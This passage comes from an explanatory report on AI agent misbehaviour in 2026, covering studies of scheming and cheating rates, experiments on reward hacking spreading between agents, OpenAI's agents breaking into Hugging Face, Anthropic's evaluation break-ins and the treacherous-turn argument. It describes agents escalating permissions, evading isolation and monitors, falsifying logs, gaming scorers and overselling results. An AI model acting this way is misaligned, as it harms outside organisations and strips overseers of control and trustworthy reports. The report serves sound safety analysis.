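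Readers also cannot use the catalogue to rank companies. Anthropic's models dominate the public cases largely because Anthropic published enough detail for METR to include them. Claude Opus 4.7 also rated seven incidents involving itself. It might be lenient towards its own behaviour, although its ratings could only change a case's position within its tier.

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more material than METR does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September 2026 Axios report that the two companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models.

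### 698 cases from public posts

The study behind the OECD's entry is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. Critics had argued that laboratory tests for scheming put models in artificial situations that encourage it, so the study looked for evidence from ordinary use. It searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

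| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick filter by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The study's abstract describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but the researchers had set the filter to keep anything borderline, and fewer than one in 200 of these posts passed the next step.

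The 698 incidents are classed as "scheming-related", a much broader category than scheming. An agent that openly disobeyed its user could qualify, and so could one that hid something with no sign of a conflicting goal. A score of 5 meant there was clear evidence of scheming-related behaviour and no equally plausible mundane explanation, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

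In the one incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

Other cases resemble the hypothetical agent that used a stray password to lift a block on deletions. One agent recognised that it could not delete certain files and found another way to delete them. Google's Gemini, running in a planning-only mode, reportedly started a second agent that had permission to edit files and used it to make changes. OpenAI's Codex noted in its written reasoning that it had read-only access, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file.

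In the Codex case, the agent had evidently registered the restriction, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely. Many other cases are harder to interpret. The set appears to include both deletions listed in the AI Incident Database, the developer's live database and the inbox whose owner kept telling the agent to stop. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain the database deletion and most of the other serious harms. They also cannot be sure that every screenshot was genuine. In a trial on 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more than the experts had agreed with each other, but the same fake could have fooled the model and both experts.

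Monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of scheming does not easily explain the increase. Growing use of agents might explain it, since several companies released popular coding agents during those months, and more agents would have produced more incidents even if each misbehaved as rarely as before. The researchers could not calculate a rate because they had no figure for total use.

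### How often agents cheat

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does provide a rate for everyday work. Its researchers used automated judges to examine 8,600 transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from their own company's agents. The paper reports severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Agents severely oversold their success in 1.8%.

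Rates are higher in demanding tests. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, run 475 times each, tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). On METR's hardest tasks, cheating accounted for 16% of the successful runs, Secure AI Now reports. That figure leaves out failed runs, so it is not comparable with AISI's. The higher rates in tests make sense because an agent has more reason to look for a shortcut when it cannot find an honest solution.

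AISI also asked the models whether they had broken the rules, and they did not always admit it. Reading their written reasoning did not expose all the cheating either. Monitoring may therefore work less well in general than METR expects it would have on its 44 cases, especially if the monitors check only the models' reasoning and not their actions.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares 20 models on the same tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table shows the share of runs in which selected models cheated. Some figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI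 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
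| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Scores vary enormously, even among models from one developer, and some of the most capable models score best. Frequent cheating is therefore not inevitable in capable agents. But a low score covers only these scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. This also makes the scenarios hard for outsiders to assess.

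Some of what the test counts as cheating may be carelessness. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have known this was wrong, or it may just have failed to check who needed the file.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All of these rates are for single agents, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, used 20,111 agents. (An agent that worked through several rounds was counted once per round.) About four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

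Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. If a test wrongly expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, for example, a correct program returns 4 and fails. An agent could cheat by adding a special rule for that sum, but the instructions forbade such rules and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier work, with a label on each piece showing whether the system had accepted it. The results below come from several experiments and are all for gpt-5.6-luna.

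| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

In teams that started with an empty record, a third of agents cheated in the first round, without any example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

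Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, while other planted agents were honest. In networks where the honest ones stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

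Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. That may not hold for Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments are good evidence that exposure to cheating causes agents to cheat, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. They are weaker evidence of how often an outbreak would start in a company, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every problem also had a test that honest work could not pass, which is a stronger temptation than agents usually face.

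### Whether overreach is adversarial

Judged by their conduct, many of these agents acted against their overseers, since they got around restrictions or gave false accounts of their work. It is much less clear that they wanted anything their users did not. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

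This fits the view that overreach is a reliability fault. Developers reward agents in training for completing tasks, so an agent may come to treat a restriction as one more obstacle. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says that agents with a broad goal and access to real systems can do damage without having any agenda. AISI also says that cheating need not involve a human-like intention to deceive, and that it depends heavily on how developers train a model. Vaid's results also fit this view. If one sentence about how a system accepts code can produce so much cheating, the obvious fix is to change the sentence and accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

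The opposing argument starts from the overseer's position. Gemini's planning mode failed as a safeguard when the model started a second agent, and it would have failed the same way if the model had been scheming. The agent that widened its confidence interval also had some idea of what a reviewer would find suspicious, which a scheming system would need too. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an investigation or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down.

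People who take this view also worry about what agents learn from cheating. Cawley (2026) is headlined *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. According to InternetUA, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Punishing the cheating can backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed its intent.

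We can compare the two views by asking whether the behaviour outlasts the task. A system with a lasting aim should pursue it in new situations, whereas a system reacting to a bad set-up should behave better when the set-up improves. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on their second problem.

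For these models, the reliability account explains the evidence better. But Vaid's agents could not learn permanently, because the experiments did not change the underlying model. If a developer trained its next model on work that included accepted cheats, a reaction to one badly designed test could become a lasting habit, and Anthropic's August result suggests that this habit might lead to other kinds of misbehavior.

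## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, to cheat on a test. OpenAI's training had probably encouraged some of the habits the agents used. The agents in Vaid's experiments, by contrast, could not learn permanently from a cheat that worked, and their cheating harmed nobody.

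This happened during an internal cybersecurity test. Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account. At OpenAI's request, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

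### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. Each task names a program and a flaw, and an agent passes by using that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

On 8 July, an agent with an apparently impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents in a shared internal software store. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, followed coordinators, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. CyberScoop reports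 that OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

Some agents also reached the internet. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day hundreds of agents switched to attacking the company. About 700 eventually took part. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a statement read out in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

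| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet | One internal team notices in late May |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes the software store, and OpenAI rebuilds it | Staff investigate a security problem, but those in charge do not know about the messages |
| 8 July | New agents start new message boards | Nobody notices |
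| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th | Nobody notices |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 and 20 July | Agents take control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert leads staff to the agents, and then to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement | |

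OpenAI therefore did not learn what its agents had done until about a week after the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats this delay as one of the main findings. OpenAI did not stop the attack either. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they found no sign that anyone had done it in response to the attack.

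### Fooling a scorer that was not there

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hoped records on Hugging Face would show them how to deceive an automated scorer. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They then spent most of their effort looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and they wanted the records to learn how it worked. Early reports, such as Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, had described the incident as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

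An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records were for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail.

The agents attacked another company to get round a check that they wrongly believed the scorer made. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed on the first day by submitting the flag.

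Many agents recorded doubts that they had permission, but usually continued. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. Another blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined the attack. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

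The agents also added false entries to the logs of their own work in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, by interfering with the system that ran their commands. All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of this technique. When the agents reasoned about the technique, their reasoning was about the automated scorer. They also reasoned often about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely and only weakly about hiding from people.

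The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They only spot-checked its work, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The basic facts, such as the number of messages and the attack itself, don't depend much on its reading, but the finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving humans is less certain because the search might have missed a few important cases.

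### Why it happened and why nobody stopped it

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents had no honest way to succeed. The agents also had very large reasoning budgets, and some ran for days. OpenAI found that some agents turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort, instead of giving up.

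Training had made this worse. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, tested the limits of their tools and communicated without permission. Some of this behaviour earned rewards. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software package broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

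Vaid's experiments could not show this kind of lasting change. When OpenAI rebuilt the software store in early July, it deleted the old messages. The agents it started on 7 July had never seen them, and the one that created the main message board did not know of any earlier board. It came up with the idea on its own in about a day. The earlier agents could not have persuaded it, so the tendency must have come from the model and the situation.

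OpenAI ran the test without the protections it uses in its public products. It later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not cover this test. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is somewhat generous to the system, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

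OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. One was the internal team's observation in late May. Another was an alert in June, which did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In July, the staff who dealt with the crash of the software store removed exposed credentials and closed a security hole. They did not realise that part of the traffic was a conversation, and when they rebuilt the store, they removed the messages that might have revealed this.

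### Negligence, an accident or a warning

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, attributes the incident to the company's neglect of basic engineering. In the PBS interview, Khlaaf said that OpenAI had built agents to attack computers, given them an impossible task and left them unmonitored in an insecure environment. Khlaaf thinks talk of agents "going rogue" benefits the company because it makes the models seem powerful and shifts blame away from the people who ran them. Khlaaf, who has audited nuclear plants, pointed out that nobody concluded the Chernobyl reactor was intelligent when it went out of control.

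The missed warnings, the absent monitors and the hundredfold reduction strongly support this reading. Other specialists made similar criticisms before the reports came out. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world. Khlaaf also attributes the agents' teamwork to companies training agents to collaborate, and suggested that messages about sacrifice and the collective may imitate hackers' forums from the early 2000s. OpenAI's findings about training fit the first point, but the second is a guess because OpenAI has not published the training data.

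Khlaaf's account is weaker on what the agents did with their instructions. Khlaaf called their goals ambiguous, but Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one flaw in one program and warned that other methods would fail. Poor isolation and monitoring explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face and why they kept going for days, but not why agents that had written down the limits of the task then went past them. The computer scientist Cal Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* explains this by arguing that a language model produces plausible text, whether or not it fits human norms. Newport compares connecting such a model to hacking tools for days to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. But many of these agents stated the norm correctly before breaking it. Newport could reply that those statements were also only plausible text. Even if so, the operator still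 has a system that can identify a restriction and plan its way around it, an ability that Newport's comparison leaves out.

Khlaaf also criticised the investigators for drawing large conclusions from the agents' messages and reasoning without the system logs. This is partly fair, because the investigators could not query the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and a model's reasoning is an uncertain guide to why it acts. But the transcripts also recorded the agents' actions, and we can establish that they attacked Hugging Face without interpreting their reasoning.

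An essay written nine days before the two reports takes a calmer view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows Perrow's term and compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student at Cornell had released a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it spread so fast that it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies. The essay argues that an accident whose causes can be understood is a gift, because it lets institutions prepare for deliberate attacks. (Perrow drew a less cheerful conclusion, that society should redesign or abandon some technologies.)

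Perrow's theory fits several details that came out after the essay. The attack required a combination of an unsolvable task, a shared software store, agents with days of spare time and a false belief about a scorer, and OpenAI had no reason to consider these together. The parts were also tightly coupled, since a method one agent discovered could reach hundreds of others within hours. The repair that erased the messages resembles the operators' response at Three Mile Island, where they made matters worse by following their training.

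The word "normal" fits less well, because Perrow used it for accidents that good management could not have prevented. OpenAI had seen the behaviour in May and had a tool that would probably have caught it. The incident also differs from earlier accidents in that the agents looked for other routes when one failed, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A stuck reactor valve cannot search for alternatives, and the Morris worm, which did spread by itself, followed a program its author had written for that purpose.

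In a personal commentary, Ajeya Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, meaning a limited failure that reveals a larger danger. Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases had mostly involved single agents that edited a test or read an answer file. In this incident, over a thousand agents worked on projects that continued after individual agents stopped. One agent that was running out of budget handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. While the newer agent was active, it gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Cotra thinks that after another jump of this size, agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruiting newer models and weakening the monitoring until they controlled the company's work.

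The scale of the agents' cooperation supports Cotra's view, and so does the fact that they later took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Axios reports that during that break-in they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Other facts fit badly with a story about takeover. The agents discussed their plans openly on a board that any employee with access could have read. The coordinator that gave out so many assignments seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no connection to the test. Cotra acknowledges that the agents made little effort to be stealthy. The 50% figure is also an impression, with no scale for measuring the remaining distance.

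Some alignment researchers have proposed a diagnosis between Khlaaf's and Cotra's. They think the models were "score-seeking", meaning they tried to get a high score from whatever was grading them, regardless of instructions or side effects. Such a model is not a schemer, because it has no long-term plan to protect and little reason to avoid being found out afterwards. These researchers still consider it a serious threat. A company that used score-seeking models for safety research might get work that only looked successful. A much more capable model might take control of the people grading it as the surest way to get a high score. And if developers punish only the cheating they notice, training may make the models' cheating harder to detect.

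This diagnosis explains the main oddity of the case, the enormous effort to satisfy an imaginary scorer, and why the agents were careless about human observers. It explains their generosity less well. Agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs in failure. Many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they may have felt they had little to lose. That explains less about the agents that arranged to send the others information about the scorer after finishing their own tasks. They gained nothing from it, since they would already have been shut down, and a mistake could have failed their own task. A habit of cooperation from training explains this better than a desire for points, and a model with that habit might also help other agents when it is supposed to be monitoring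 them.

The facts favour a combination of Khlaaf's reading and the score-seeking one. OpenAI's neglect explains why the attack was possible and lasted so long, while the models' training explains why they attempted it. Cotra's forecast may prove right, but it depends on what later models are like, which the events of July cannot settle. Khlaaf's claim that basic practices "could have perfectly prevented" the incident is plausible for this case, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

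### Other incidents that reached outsiders in 2026

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which versions of Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The company later found a fourth case, from January. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the connection was open.

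The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that it had left the exercise. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that, in the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but a fault in Anthropic's set-up blocked the command. The model then broke into an outside machine.

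In July, Anthropic judged that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It changed its mind in a later assessment, in which it reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident and added clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no attempt to evade oversight.

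This revision is relevant to the dispute about OpenAI. Anthropic's first explanation was much like Khlaaf's, and it was correct that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but only experiments on the models showed that it was incomplete. The assessment also gives a reason for caution about monitoring. Anthropic found that its newer reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated would have misled them.

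OpenAI's agents had affected other outsiders before July. From mid-May, they used a dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents shared tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

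The public learned of this in September from independent researchers and Reuters. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was similar to cases it had already shared. Reuters then found ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for messages, including a chemistry teacher's site. ITPro compares this activity to spam, since the agents had not hacked the sites. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also requested one Vanderbilt University web address tens of thousands of times, which left a user's access key in a public log.

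The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, according to Nolan. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for disclosing such behaviour, SiliconANGLE reports. OpenAI told ITPro that its review was continuing and that it had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale.

### Whether the agents acted against their overseers

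The record includes AI systems acting against the people who oversee them. The agents in the Hugging Face case got round the isolation that OpenAI had imposed, recognised that they were acting outside the task and falsified parts of their own logs. We can describe these actions without deciding whether software has intentions. METR's catalogue already contained milder examples of the same conduct, but in July the agents damaged another company's security. The case also fits the MIT category for systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, a category the databases had hardly used.

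There is still no public record of a system scheming in the full sense, which means hiding its aims so that it could pursue them later. The German wiki case comes closer than the Hugging Face attack, because agents there tried to keep communicating after people had acted to stop them. But in both cases, the known facts also fit a system that was trying too hard to finish a job.

The attack also does not change the balance of the wider record, because it would add only one entry, however many agents took part, to databases that hold thousands of cases of fraud, deepfakes and ordinary malfunctions. But counts of past harm are a poor measure of the attack's importance, since agents capable of it have existed for only a short time.

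Confidence in the surviving claim should depend on how thoroughly people have investigated. OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and gave the three researchers six days on its premises. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that dozens of fully independent people should have had as long as they needed. The investigation covered events only through 13 July, which left out the next six days, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. If any of those agents had begun working against the company for reasons beyond the test, the evidence would most likely be from that period.

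## Why present failures may say little about more capable systems

In all the cases so far, people could stop, change or replace the system and then work out what had gone wrong. Some researchers expect this to end once AI systems are much more capable. They also worry that a long record of corrected failures will make developers too confident about systems they cannot correct.

### The treacherous turn

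The best-known version of this argument is an imagined history in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, AI systems gradually take over driving trains, cars and military vehicles. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, and engineers respond with smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude, with good statistical support, that smarter AI systems are safer. A research group then develops a system with general intelligence and tests it in a sealed environment. The system becomes more cooperative as it becomes more capable, so the researchers let it out, with fatal results.

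Bostrom, a philosopher, uses the term "treacherous turn" for a system that behaves well while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, acts on its own aims without warning. The accident figures in his story accurately showed that smarter systems were better at judging situations. But a truck's braking record gives no information about what a system would do once it no longer needed its makers' approval, because no truck was ever in that position.

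The argument needs five premises:

1. A system can have aims that differ from those its developers intended.
2. While the system is weak, cooperation serves those aims, so it behaves just as a system with good aims would.
3. The system can tell when it has become strong enough to stop cooperating.
4. It does not give itself away before then, either by a clumsy early attempt or by a smaller failure of the same kind.
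5. Once it acts, people can no longer correct it.

The system need not care about its own survival. If it expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, it may accept being shut down. Bostrom suggests that it might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure draw a false lesson and trust the next system more. Nothing in the public record suggests that this has happened. Anyone who took the idea far enough to treat every failure as a possible trick could no longer learn from failures.

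The system does not have to start out deceitful either. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and greater ability makes it better at both. Then, with the same goal, it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. GPT-4o's training similarly rewarded users' approval, and flattery was about the most that model could do to get it.

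### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give a more general version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals, so developers can study a failure and try again. In the second, a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at almost everything, would succeed if it tried, and nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Developers therefore have to rely in the second period on methods they could test only in the first.

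The book's online supplement illustrates this with a colleague called Bob, whom somebody wants to make dictator of a country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch for abuses of power. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. This holds even if Bob sincerely intends to be fair, since he might change once he had the army. Even the sepsis model, which had no intentions, became unreliable when COVID-19 changed what a fever indicated.

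Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers are learning enough even now. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement, they compare AI companies with NASA after the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the probable cause to a worn silver-plated wire near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, nobody designs the inside of a language model part by part. When a model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

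This describes much of the industry's response to sycophancy, but it understates what investigators have learned. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to particular reward signals, and Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5's break-in to see what would have stopped it. Still, both companies explained the behaviour by training or circumstances rather than by a mechanism inside the model, which leaves engineers with less to go on than NASA had.

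Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that any clear AI disaster will come from a system much weaker than the ones they fear, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second. They think people could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI system's help, companies might respond that the real danger was bad users, or that a smarter system would have seen through the terrorist's requests. They also do not expect visible danger to grow in proportion to a system's ability. They write that an AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

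In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that people had largely ignored earlier warning signs, and that it would not be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape. The July 2026 attack, however, was major news. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning afterward to improve safety.

Their worry about wrong lessons has held up better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, one of its critics. One is that the company told Congress its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, a position it later retreated from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

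### Safety that depends on weakness

If present systems are safe mainly because they are weak, their good record is weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe. METR's reviewers came close to this view of Anthropic's models in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that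 Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves, so their review is an expert opinion on the quality of an argument. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

The argument they assessed relies partly on the past. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The last column of the table gives the doubt that someone persuaded by Bostrom would raise about each reason.

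| Anthropic's ground | How unlikely it makes hidden misalignment | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Claude models | Unlikely | Earlier models may have been too weak to gain from acting on bad aims |
| Experience with training designed adversarially | Somewhat unlikely | Misalignment that arises by accident may look different |
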